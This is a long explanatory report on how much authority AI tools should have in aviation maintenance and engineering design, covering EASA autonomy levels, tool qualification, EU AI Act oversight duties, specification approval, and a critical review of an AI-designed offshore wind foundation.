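Suppose a model estimates corrosion from where an aircraft has flown and how long it stood in salty air. If the model only shows the estimate to a planner, it is at Level 1A. If it suggests inspecting in March instead of June, it is at 1B. If it changes the schedule itself, but the planner sees every change and can reverse it, it is at Level 2. If it reschedules the whole fleet and contacts the planner only about unusual cases, it is at 3A.

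The model is equally accurate in all four arrangements, but they differ in who would notice a mistake. An inspection that comes too early wastes hangar time, but the technicians will see that they found nothing, whereas one that comes too late lets corrosion grow undetected. An airline could therefore reasonably let the system bring inspections forward by itself but require approval to postpone one.

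Thermography uses an infrared camera to find hidden damage, which changes how heat spreads through a part. A tool that marks suspicious areas on the image is at Level 1A, and one that recommends rejecting the part is at 1B. In both cases the inspector decides whether the part is sound and signs for the inspection. But the signature does not show whether the inspector looked at the whole image or only at the marks. What the airline has to prove about the tool depends partly on which the inspector did.

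### When the tool itself needs approval

In aviation, qualifying a tool means showing formally that people can rely on it for a particular task. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out when AI tools used by approved organisations, such as manufacturers and maintenance firms, should need qualification. A tool may not need it if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is EASA's stated position, not yet a rule. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, similarly requires qualification when a tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output.

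Fully verifying a tool's output includes checking the images it did not mark. In an invented batch of 1,000 thermographic images, 20 show real damage. The tool marks 60 images, 18 of them correctly. An inspector who examines only those 60 will reject the 42 false alarms and may feel that the check was thorough, but the two damaged parts that the tool missed will go back into service without anyone having looked at them. The inspector verified the tool's alarms but relied on it for the other 940 images, so on EASA's reasoning the tool needs qualification.

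If the inspector instead reads all 1,000 images before seeing any marks, the tool may need no authority. At a minute per image, that takes nearly 17 hours instead of one hour. The airline saves no labour but may catch more damage. If the tool and the inspector each miss one damaged part in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same part about once in 5,000 images. The second reading adds much less if both tend to miss damage in the same faint images. An inspector who sees the marks first is also not fully independent, because people readily over-rely on such tools.

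Checking a random sample of the unmarked images is a useful compromise because it shows roughly how often the tool misses damage. It does not verify the images outside the sample, so it can support a case for qualification but not replace one.

The same choice arises in design. If an AI system lays out pipe supports and a separate stress program checks every one, the firm can treat the layout as a draft. The firm then relies on the stress program and on whoever chose the loads it uses.

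An organisation can either check every output independently or qualify the tool by proving that it is reliable enough to depend on. It cannot defend using an unqualified tool when its reviewers have time to look only at what the tool points out.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 concerns how providers build them. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, by means that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The overseers must be able to:

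- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also ensure that the input data they control is relevant and representative, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. An employer that allowed half a day to review three weeks of design work would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

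A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, including those on lifts and pressure equipment. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers safety components in the operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

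Many design and maintenance tools meet neither test. A program that drafts bridge drawings is not part of the bridge, and Annex III does not mention structural design. An AI system that shuts a gas valve when it detects a leak is clearly high-risk. One that suggests which water pump to service next probably is not, though this is less certain if nobody else would notice a failing pump. A scheduler that assigns jobs to technicians according to their behaviour or personal traits can also be high-risk, because Annex III covers employment. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification.

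A system's authority can also affect its legal classification. A system on the Annex III list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for example, only prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption is easier to argue for at Level 1A than at Level 2.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadlines in 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for Annex III systems, originally due to start on 2 August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope.

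The Act mostly does not apply directly to AI in certified aircraft, but Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the duties of airlines and maintenance firms still come mainly from aviation law. EASA's first step was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second notice is to apply this framework to each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that the second notice was due in 2026. It had not appeared by 10 September, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments on the first.

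### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) contrasts this with EASA's preference for writing the framework first. The FAA uses its existing certification process and settles new questions case by case, in documents called issue papers.

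An early test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose it because little could go wrong, since it has assurance level D and the pilot can ignore it. It would be at Level 1B on EASA's scale. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, the applicant, so the paper's favourable view of the project is partly the applicant's own. The case also provides little evidence about systems with more authority, because the hardest questions did not come up.

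Both agencies want to begin with models that stop learning before they enter service. Neither had accepted a method for the most critical functions, and the joint industry standard they were helping to write covered only levels C and D. But the FAA worries that this standard mainly covers how developers build a model and doesn't cover the finished product enough. It wants applicants to state and prove properties such as the model's expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly.

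An organisation outside aviation can use both approaches. EASA's levels describe what the person is supposed to do, while the FAA's measurements help show whether the system is good enough for that arrangement to work.

### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, thinks EASA's scale already gives AI too much authority. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could be read as granting AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work, as Level 2B does.

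The fullest version of the argument is in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, by the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA. They say an AI system should offer a pilot options, never a single fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should choose and start any action. If the system shared the decision, they argue, it might be unclear who was liable, and people might act to protect themselves instead of making the best choice. The associations also want maintenance staff to be able to audit, adjust and challenge AI outputs, and they reject systems whose reasoning nobody can trace.

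In Halldale's article, EASA said that it classifies systems by their authority, limits how critical they may be at first, and does not allow them to keep learning in service. This did not directly answer the objection. Issue 02 comes closer to answering it. At Level 2, the user keeps full oversight and stays accountable, and EASA considers the question of who is accountable unchanged from present practice. It expects to need something new only at Level 3.

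That answer is weak at Level 2B. If a system makes some decisions in relative independence, as Issue 02 puts it, the person remains accountable for decisions they did not make and may have had only seconds to notice. The pilots' worry about liability seems justified here. EASA itself told the Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a human in the loop is not enough.

The pilots' own remedy, a system that only offers options, can still steer the decision by leaving out the best one, and EASA would continue to class it as 1B. A planner who sees three possible repair dates may never ask whether the pump should run at all. Options help only if the person has enough time and information to reject them all.

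The pilots' rule is still a sensible default for most maintenance and design work. The main argument for letting a system act on its own is that a pilot may have only seconds to react. A maintenance planner usually has days, so waiting for approval does little harm. The dispute may reach other industries before it is settled in aviation. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, but the owner of a wind farm can often give a system the same degree of authority without asking anyone.

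### Choosing a level

EASA's scale describes the possible arrangements but not how to choose between them for a given decision. Four factors should determine the choice: how severe an error would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how much time there is, and how good the independent checks are. The following procedure considers them in order. Its limits are starting points, and an organisation may have good reasons to set them differently.

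1. **Describe the whole decision, and what happens if nobody responds.** EASA warns against slicing a system into small functions when classifying it. "When do we inspect these bolts?" is a decision, while "sort these readings" is only a part of one.
2. **Judge severity by the worst credible error, assuming that everyone accepts it.** If somebody could die, start no higher than Level 1B. If the loss is only money, Level 2 may be acceptable. Level 3 suits decisions whose errors are cheap and easy to see.
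3. **Find the last moment at which somebody can undo the action.** This may be when a workshop cuts the steel or an aircraft takes off. Any approval has to come before it.
4. **Compare the time needed with the time available.** The time to notice a proposal, review it and stop it must add up to less than the time before it becomes irreversible. The reviewers must also have enough hours for all the proposals they receive.
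5. **Examine the independent checks.** They should cover what the system left out as well as what it proposed. A full check can justify more authority. Without one, either qualify the tool or give it less.
6. **Take the lowest level that any of these steps allows.** If errors in one direction are much worse than in the other, split the decision and give each part its own level.

Some decisions, such as an emergency shutdown, can be too urgent for human review but too dangerous to leave to an unproven system. In these cases, the limits that engineers set in advance usually belong in a conventional protection system, while the AI system gives early warning.

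The table applies the procedure to some illustrative cases.

| Decision | Worst credible error | Reversible until | Independent check | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing air filters in an office building | Stuffy rooms and wasted filters | The next visit | Occupants and airflow readings | 3A |
| Sizing a relief valve for a pressure vessel | The vessel bursts | The plant starts up, at growing cost | Separate calculation by an engineer | 1B |
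| Clearing aircraft panels from thermographic images | A damaged panel flies | The aircraft leaves | Inspector reads every image first | 1A |
| Shutting down a reactor as pressure rises | Explosion | Seconds | None in time | 1A for warnings; a conventional system acts |

In a longer invented example, an AI system monitors the bolts that hold the blades on 60 offshore wind turbines and proposes about 25 changes a week to the inspection plan. A loose bolt could lead to the loss of a blade or injure a crew, so the severity suggests Level 1B. An engineer has 72 hours after a proposal to reinstate a postponed inspection, because the vessel's route is then fixed. Noticing a change takes up to eight hours, reviewing it takes 20 minutes and reinstating the inspection takes an hour, so there is enough time to deal with any single change.

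Reviewing all 25 changes would take the engineer more than eight hours a week, and the owner has set aside six. The owner could add a reviewer, or let the system make the 15 changes that only bring an inspection forward, while the engineer watches and can cancel them. Reviewing the remaining ten would then take three hours and 20 minutes. Under this second option, the system is at Level 2B for earlier inspections and Level 1B for postponements.

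The vessel can visit only a limited number of turbines on each trip, so if the system brings one inspection forward, it may postpone another without the engineer's approval. The owner therefore has to limit the system's authority to changes that delay no other inspection, and have ordinary scheduling software block all other changes until the engineer approves them.

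## Checking how the system has read the design intent

Limiting a system's authority does little good if the system has misinterpreted the design intent. An optimiser that can only make suggestions can still spend hours improving a part against the wrong requirements, and the engineer who reviews the result will probably check it against the same requirements and so miss the error. It takes less work to check the requirements before any design exists.

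### Where engineers record intent

Several kinds of record each hold only part of the design intent. The examples in the table describe a hypothetical steel bracket that carries a pump's control box.

| Record | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the design must do, such as carry 80 kg | Needs that seemed too obvious to write down |
| Constraints | Limits on the solution, such as using the four existing bolts | Whether the limit comes from physics, law or habit |
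| Parametric model | How the shape responds when a dimension changes | Purposes that have nothing to do with geometry |
| Design rationale | Reasons for choices, and the alternatives the designer rejected | Choices that nobody thought worth explaining |
| Change history | Who changed what, and when | The reason, unless somebody wrote it down, and anything that has never changed |

In computer-aided design (CAD), engineers build parametric models from dimensions and rules, so that changing one dimension updates the rest of the shape. If a rule places a hole 20 mm from the edge of a plate, the hole moves when the plate gets wider, whereas a hole with fixed coordinates stays where it is. Two models can therefore have the same shape and still respond differently to edits (*From XR Sketches to CAD*, 2026).

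CAD researchers often use "design intent" for these relationships alone. *ReliCAD* (2026), for example, defines it as the geometric structures, constraints and feature dependencies involved in building a model. By that definition, a tool could preserve the bracket's design intent without any record of why the bracket has a hole. Buyers should ask what a supplier means by the term. Even the narrow kind of intent is easy to lose. *HistCAD* (2026) found that an edit can reach the requested dimension and rebuild without errors, yet fail to preserve what it should.

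### From a request to a specification

Suppose a manager sends this request to an AI system: "Make the control-box bracket cheaper. It has to carry 80 kg, fit the existing bolts and not shake. Same finish as the others." A language model has to turn this into a structured specification, a list of separate requirements that a design program can use. This work has four parts, even if the model does them in one pass, and each part tends to go wrong in a different way.

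The model first extracts quantities and units. Here, it converts 80 kg to a load of about 785 newtons. The typical error is to attach a correct number to the wrong thing, such as taking 80 kg as the weight of the box alone when the manager meant the box and its cables.

The model then fills gaps with assumptions. "Not shake" gives no figure, so the model might require a lowest natural frequency of 30 hertz. That may be sensible, but the usual mistake is to list the figure as though the manager had asked for it. Requirements written as free text make such assumptions more likely. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that they often leave conditions vague and timing implicit, and refer to outside documents.

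Ranking comes next, because the cheapest bracket is unlikely to be the stiffest. A model can easily make cost the goal and treat everything else as a bare minimum, which produces a bracket that only just meets the 30 hertz the model itself made up. The manager might gladly have paid a little more for a margin. (When the competing aims belong to different teams, they need an agreed procedure for settling them.)

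Finally, the model should link each item to its source. "The others" presumably refers to a paint specification, and the model may cite an outdated version, or a real document that does not support the item. One safeguard is to keep the original words in view. The building-code checker in *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (2026) passes on the user's request along with the structured version, and is instructed to provide snippets of the rules as evidence. *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025) describes a database for aircraft certification that ties each entry to a document, chapter and page. It also has fields for whether a person has verified the entry and who did so. The database is still under construction, and the team is testing spot checks because verifying every entry would take too much effort.

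Some tools add a sorting step. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes one that splits free text into single requirements, filters out those that software cannot verify against a model of the system, and turns the rest into formal queries. The tool did this well in three test scenarios. But the requirements it filters out are the ones that most need a person's attention, and they would include "not shake" until somebody set a numerical limit for it.

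### How well models read requirements, drawings and CAD

The most direct test for written requirements is *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), which used 13 requirements for a robotic arm from a NASA design challenge. Three evaluators agreed on the faults in each requirement, and ten models then looked for those faults 100 times each. Claude Opus 4.7 typically found 33% of the faults, and about half of those it reported were not real. GPT-5 found 47% but raised more false alarms.

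The models had only a simple prompt and no worked examples, and the newest dated from April 2026. Current systems may do better, although newer models were not consistently better within the study. Most worrying for design intent, Opus 4.7 typically missed 89% of the cases where a requirement did not accurately express the need behind it. It also missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs, but the set seems to have contained only one, judging by the published rates.

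Drawings are also difficult. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 complete drawing sheets, and counted an answer as correct only if it had all the essential content. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 53%. In a sample of the errors, 47% came from failing to work out how parts of the drawing related to each other, and 12% came from misreading a detail. In a test with four models, adding enlarged sections to the whole sheet raised the average from 36% to 49%, so it is worth giving a system close-ups of a large drawing along with the whole sheet.

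Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint2CAD*, tested six models on what looks like an easier task, deciding whether a drawing and a shaded picture show the same part. The models were right 52% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A system may therefore summarise a drawing fluently and still have matched it to the wrong part.

Models that generate CAD have improved, but they still miss requirements. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on writing programs for 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 58% of those solids broke at least one engineering or manufacturing requirement.

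Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, tested the much newer GPT-6 Astra on cases from engineering practice. All 12 designs it produced from text met every listed requirement, but some had gaps where parts should have joined, or drive components with nothing to hold them in place, because the list did not mention these details. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that a design can meet every listed requirement and still not work.

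### Approving the specification first

The engineer should therefore approve the specification before the system generates any design. This procedure separates what the client asked for from what the system added:

1. The engineer reads the original request and notes the few things the design must not get wrong.
2. The system restates each requirement as a single testable statement, next to the original words and a link to the source.
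3. It marks every value as stated, calculated or assumed, and gives the reason for each assumption and the likely effect if it is wrong.
4. It lists what it could not find, such as a missing drawing, an undefined term, or a feature of the existing design with no recorded purpose.
5. People who know the equipment answer the open questions, and the record shows who gave each answer.
6. A named engineer approves a numbered version. The design program works only from that version, and any later change needs a new approval.

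The first step matters because the system's restatement will omit any requirement that the system overlooked, and an engineer who starts from the restatement will tend to check only what is in it. A second language model is a poor substitute for the engineer's own notes because the models in the requirements study missed many faults.

People soon approve long lists of assumptions without reading them. The system should put at the top the assumptions that could injure somebody if they are wrong, and group routine values taken from a company standard.

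There is good evidence that it helps when the system asks questions first. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, took precise descriptions of CAD parts and removed some dimensions or made them contradictory. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked directly from the test descriptions, about half of which had been altered this way, 14.6% of its results were unusable. When it asked clarifying questions first, that figure fell to 4.8%, and the average error in the shape fell by 60%. A small model trained to ask such questions reduced the error further.

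In that experiment, another AI model played the user and always had the right answer available. In a further test with 100 parts, people wrote the vague requests and answered the questions. Experts gave the specially trained model 0.79 out of 1 for resolving the ambiguities, compared with about 0.93 in the simulation. Real projects are harder still because sometimes nobody knows the answer.

### The missing drain hole

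In this illustrative example, the bracket is an open steel tray that stands outdoors, with a 12 mm hole at its lowest point to drain rainwater. The designer thought the hole's purpose was obvious and never wrote it down. Years later, the owner needs 400 more brackets and uses an optimiser to cut their cost. Drilling each hole costs €2, so the optimiser removes it and saves €800. The new bracket carries the load, fits the bolts, meets the vibration limit and has the right finish. After a few winters of standing water, the trays rust through.

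| Check | Result | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and vibration calculations | Pass, with a slightly stiffer tray | No |
| Comparison with the written requirements | All pass | No |
| Restating the request | Accurate | No |
| Listing assumptions | "Assumed: indoor use" | Only if the engineer thinks of rain |
| Listing features with no recorded purpose | "12 mm hole at lowest point: no purpose found" | Yes, before the design starts |
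| Comparing the old and new shapes | One hole missing | Yes, but only after the design exists |

Most checks start from the requirements and test whether the design meets them. No requirement mentions the hole, so the new bracket passes these checks without it. Listing features with no recorded purpose means starting from the old bracket instead and looking for the requirement each feature serves.

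Once the question is on the list, a maintenance technician can probably answer it in a minute. The engineer should then add the hole's purpose to the specification ("rainwater must drain from the tray"), not just the hole, so that the optimiser can still move the hole or tilt the tray. If nobody knows what the hole is for, it should stay. Keeping it costs €800, which is probably less than replacing one failed bracket and control box.

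Real systems do lose holes, though usually by accident. In one of the tests by Zou and colleagues, making a housing deeper filled in its existing hole openings because the model had not linked the holes to the depth. Singh and colleagues checked for such damage by asking models to edit existing parts and measuring whether specified features remained intact. Between 59% and 72% of the edits made the requested change without damaging any of those features. But the researchers had decided beforehand which features to protect, which nobody had done in the bracket example.

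### Process plants as code

A process plant has thousands of features like the drain hole, and the reasons for them are scattered across drawings, spreadsheets and emails. Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose defining the whole plant in text files under version control, the method programmers use to track every change to their software. They call this Plant-as-Code.

Suppose an agent raises the design pressure of a vessel from 10 bar to 16 bar. The reviewer sees the old and new lines of the text file, the request that led to the change, and which checks did and did not run. Engineers do not need to read the text files, because software can highlight the same differences on a familiar piping diagram. The agent works on a separate copy, and the official description changes only after an engineer authorises the merge.

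The files also record what depends on what. A pipe's size points to a flow rate, which points to the operating case the plant has to handle. If that case changes, the software can immediately list the affected items. Automated checks then look for badly formed files, valves that appear in one document but not another, broken mass or energy balances, and safety problems such as inadequate separation distances.

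In the bracket example, the missing hole would appear as a deleted line, which is easier to spot than a difference between two finished drawings compared by eye. But the software can only require the agent to give a reason for the deletion, and "reduces drilling cost" would be accurate. The reviewer still has to ask what the hole was for, and is less likely to ask if the same change deletes 300 other lines.

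*Engineering as Code* (Song, 2026) goes further, arguing that the main obstacle to AI in engineering is the lack of such a text form, not the ability of the models. The results on requirements and drawings make that hard to accept. With clear text, a model would not have to interpret a crowded drawing, but the text would not show that a requirement fails to express what the client needs. Schweidtmann and Demeyer more cautiously treat the models' ability as one obstacle among several.

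Researchers have demonstrated parts of the approach, such as generating simulations from text and answering questions about piping diagrams. There is little evidence from industry. According to *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), the early pilots used closed software and their details are confidential, so outsiders cannot examine or reproduce the results. That paper presents an open platform that checks each revision across disciplines and stores the evidence with it, which should make independent tests easier. Schweidtmann and Demeyer offer the full sequence, from a request to an authorised change, only as an illustration, and they give no measurements of whether reviewers catch more errors this way.

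### Intent that nobody can write down

Experienced engineers may object that these methods miss the most important part of design intent. Much of what they know is tacit and hard to turn into rules. *The Knowledge Cliff* (Farid, 2026), an article from the software company Leo AI, says that every engineering department has one person whom everyone consults when a drawing doesn't make sense. An approved specification could even do harm if people assume it is complete.

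No specification will ever be complete, and the objection is correct on that point. Software can recover some unstated information. For example, Stoppa and colleagues plan to use a model to add implied topics and keywords to each aviation rule. But this method can recover only what the documents imply, and no document implied anything about the drain hole.

People can often recognise a problem that they could not have described in advance. Before approving the specification, the engineer can show a maintenance technician two or three rough layouts, perhaps from earlier projects, and ask what is wrong with them. If the technician says "You can't get the motor out", the engineer can add a requirement for clear space above the pump. The engineer can also go through the life of the part, including transport, lifting, rain, frost, cleaning and repair. This can reveal that a new design needs a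 drain hole, even when there is no earlier design to prompt the question.

Keeping every unexplained feature is also a problem, because designs gradually fill up with details that nobody dares to remove, including some that never had a purpose. *From XR Sketches to CAD* notes that designers deliberately leave some aspects of a shape open, and that the AI may need to ask before changing anything. If the designer has retired, an engineer can investigate the expensive features and leave the cheap ones alone.

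Some decisions, such as whether a layout will be easy to maintain, depend mostly on tacit knowledge. For these, the system should offer several different layouts and let an experienced person choose, because a technician might immediately reject the layout that scores best against the written list.

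## Reviewing a design produced by AI

After a specification is approved, someone still has to check whether the finished design meets it. An AI system can produce drawings, calculations and a report that all agree because they come from the same model of the structure. If that model is wrong, every document is wrong in the same way, so a reviewer needs checks that start from information outside those documents.

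### Six checks, in order

Each check below relies on the earlier ones. A strength calculation is useless if the lengths are in the wrong unit, and reviewers don't need to discuss the price of a design that violates the code.

| Check | What a program can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Units and geometry | Test that units are consistent, parts join and supports exist | Look at a picture of the model and confirm that it shows the right structure |
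| 2. Independent recalculation | Solve the design again with other software | Choose a method with different assumptions, and explain any difference |
| 3. Code limits | Compare each stress, deflection and fatigue life with its limit | Decide which code applies and interpret unclear clauses |
| 4. Missing load cases | Compare the designer's list with the code's list | Think of situations that nobody listed |
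| 5. Manufacturability | Flag known problems, such as plates too thick for the workshop | Ask the people who will build, inspect and lift the parts |
| 6. Trade-offs | Show the alternatives and what each costs | Decide which compromise is acceptable |

Before opening the design package, the reviewer should estimate a few results by hand, such as the total weight, because a mistake in units rarely stops a program from running. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, had AI agents build simulation models of factories from written descriptions. Of 243 attempts, 30 produced a model that ran normally but gave wrong answers. In two of these, the agent had read minutes as hours, so the factory's output was 60 times too low, an error that a rough estimate would have revealed.

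A picture is a good way to present geometry for review. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws each beam or frame with its supports and loads, then waits for the user to confirm the drawing before calculating anything. This step is meant to catch typical misreadings, such as taking the length of one span for the length of the whole beam.

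The recalculation should start from the drawings and the specification, because the designer's input file may already contain the error. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared three kinds of check by planting 45 defects in correct models. Checking that each model built and ran caught four. Eight general tests of the model's behaviour, such as whether every part that enters the factory is accounted for, caught 11. Comparing the model with a separately built one caught 32.

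Software is best at checking designs against engineering code limits. A program with the rule for free edges would have immediately flagged the 30-inch plate edges on the I-35W bridge. But someone has to confirm that the program has the right rules. China Daily's *Largest shipbuilder exploring automated design* (2026) reports that AI tools at the Chinese shipbuilder CSSC compare design standards and verify parameters, and that expert teams still validate every result.

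A load case is a set of conditions that the design has to withstand, such as a certain wind and sea with the turbine running. A program can report that a case listed in the design code is missing, but it is much less likely to identify one that the code doesn't list, such as a contractor piling gravel on a bridge. If the reviewer adds a case, the design has to go through the second and third checks again.

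The last two checks depend on the people who will build or own the design. A welder may see that nobody can reach a joint to weld it, and an owner may prefer a slightly heavier design that is easier to repair.

### How the AI Engineer works

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, put an AI-produced design in front of an outside approval body. Their system, the AI Engineer, designed the floating steel foundation for a 20 MW offshore wind turbine. A language model runs the sequence and decides which engineering program to use next, while conventional programs do the calculations:

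1. The language model turns the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the applicable rules into a structured specification.
2. A structural optimiser starts with a large block of material. A solver, the program that calculates forces and deformations, shows which parts carry little load. The optimiser removes material there and puts some back where stress is high, until the stiffness hardly changes.
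3. The system scales this layout up to the required power. It keeps the depth below water fixed and widens everything else, at first by the square root of the increase in power. Going from 5 MW to 20 MW would therefore double the width. A further calculation then adjusts this factor to save steel.
4. A second optimiser varies the diameters and wall thicknesses for up to 100 rounds, looking for the lightest foundation that stays within limits on tilt, strength, vibration and fatigue. It uses a simplified calculation for most candidates because full simulations take too long.
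5. A program called Zwind simulates the turbine, foundation and mooring lines together in wind and waves.
6. The system produces drawings and a report.

After each phase, the system compares the results with preset thresholds and replans if something has failed. It repairs a faulty mesh (the grid of small elements that the solver uses). If the foundation violates a strength limit, the system changes the dimensions or goes back to an earlier layout. It picks these remedies from a fixed list and logs them, so an outsider can reconstruct what happened.

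When the solver does not converge on an answer, the system may relax the solver's tolerance and accept a less exact one. This is common and often harmless, but the reviewer should ask for a list of every such change and have the final design solved again at the original tolerance.

An automated reviewer then scores the design from 0 to 100 on five dimensions. Steel per megawatt counts for 30% of the total, cost per kilowatt for 25%, and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life for 15% each. A design passes with a total of at least 85 and no dimension under 60. Separately, the system requires the design to stay within all the structural limits. The reviewer uses figures from the earlier steps and runs no simulations of its own.

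### The 8.1% saving

The human-designed baseline was TuQiang, a 20 MW floating demonstration turbine that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The AI-produced foundation uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang's, a saving of 8.1%, or about 450 tonnes in total. In the team's simulations, the lighter foundation stayed within its strength limits, avoided resonance with the rotor and met its fatigue target with a safety factor of three.

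Yu and colleagues also report an 8.1% lower capital cost per kilowatt, but this may not be a separate improvement. The new figures for steel and cost are both 0.919 times the old ones, which suggests that the team scaled the cost in proportion to the steel. If so, 55% of the automated reviewer's score depends largely on one measurement.

The designs being compared also have to be at the same stage. Engineers usually add steel as they work out joints, access and lifting points, and the AI Engineer does not yet produce weld maps, inspection schedules or lifting plans. The team says it treats fabrication only approximately. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper. They could supply reliable data on the baseline, but nobody outside the project has repeated the comparison.

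### Does the approval validate the automated reviewer?

A classification society sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks designs against them. Yu and colleagues submitted their highest-scoring design (91 points) to the China Classification Society (CCS) for Approval in Principle. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the overall concept and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The society issued the certificate after the team responded with further analyses and design changes.

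This is good evidence that an AI system can produce a workable concept. Yu and colleagues also draw the larger conclusion, on weak evidence, that the approval shows the 85-point threshold to be "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment".

Only one design was submitted. If only one in five designs scoring above 85 could win approval, a single submission would still succeed 20% of the time. No design scoring below 85 was submitted, so the result cannot show that the society would have rejected one. The society also approved a revised version, after asking about moorings and stability, which are not among the five scored dimensions.

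The team's choice of threshold causes a further problem. They set it at the 90th percentile of scores from reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so roughly nine in ten of those accepted designs would fail the automated review. Such a threshold is useful for choosing, from thousands of candidates, designs that compare well with existing projects, but it does not separate acceptable designs from unacceptable ones.

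The weights also favour economy. A design with full marks for capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life, but 70 for steel and cost, would score 83.5 and fail. One with the minimum of 60 for both fatigue life and ease of construction would pass if it averaged 96 on the other three. Because the score mostly ranks designs by economy, protecting the public depends on the separate structural limits, which should still stop an unsafe design.

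Approval in Principle also covers only the concept. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that detailed design, fabrication and final approval are still to come. Other societies describe their versions similarly. DNV says its approval confirms that a design is feasible and has no significant technical obstacles. Under ABS's *AIP Novel Concept Cutsheet*, the approval comes with a list of conditions and a road map of the work still needed for final approval. According to Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle*, the certificate does not guarantee later approval or that the design can meet any code.

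### What the agreement figures measure

For the paper's other evidence, the team scored 11 existing floating wind projects twice, once with the automated reviewer and once against published classification rules. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and differed by 3.9 points on average. If the correlation was calculated across the 11 projects, a project's rank typically differed by two or three places between the two sets.

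Yu and colleagues also report "high agreement" in 89% of projects, meaning that both scores were at least 60 and no more than 15 points apart. But nine of the 11 projects would be 82%, and ten would be 91%. Eight of nine projects would give 89%, if the team left two out. So would 49 of 55 scores, counting five dimensions for each of the 11 projects. The second explanation seems likelier, because the paper plots the comparison dimension by dimension. The reported correlation is also hard to reconcile with 11 projects, which without ties can give 0.709 or 0.718 but nothing in between. Until the team clarifies this, the 89% is best read as a share of individual scores.

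The same team produced both sets of scores and had also used these projects to calibrate the automated reviewer. It is unclear how safety rules could produce a score for cost. The comparison included no designs known to be bad, so it could not test whether the automated reviewer would reject one.

In a fairer test, an outside panel would review perhaps 20 designs without seeing their scores. Half would fall below the threshold, and some would contain planted errors, as in the factory experiment. If the panel rejected mostly the low-scoring and faulty designs, the team would have good reason to trust the score.

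### Why optimisers find the gaps in a model

Every engineering model leaves something out. When engineers design by hand, these omissions often do little harm, because engineers tend to keep some distance from the limits and repeat arrangements that have worked before. An optimiser removes any margin that the model shows as unused. If the model understates the load on a certain shape, that shape looks better than it is, and an optimiser following the calculated numbers moves towards it.

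Suppose a program understates loads by 20%. An engineer designs a brace that uses 80% of its strength according to the program, so the true figure is 100%. An optimiser trims the same brace until the program shows 98%, and the true figure is then 123%. (The numbers are illustrative, and safety factors in the code may cover part of the difference.)

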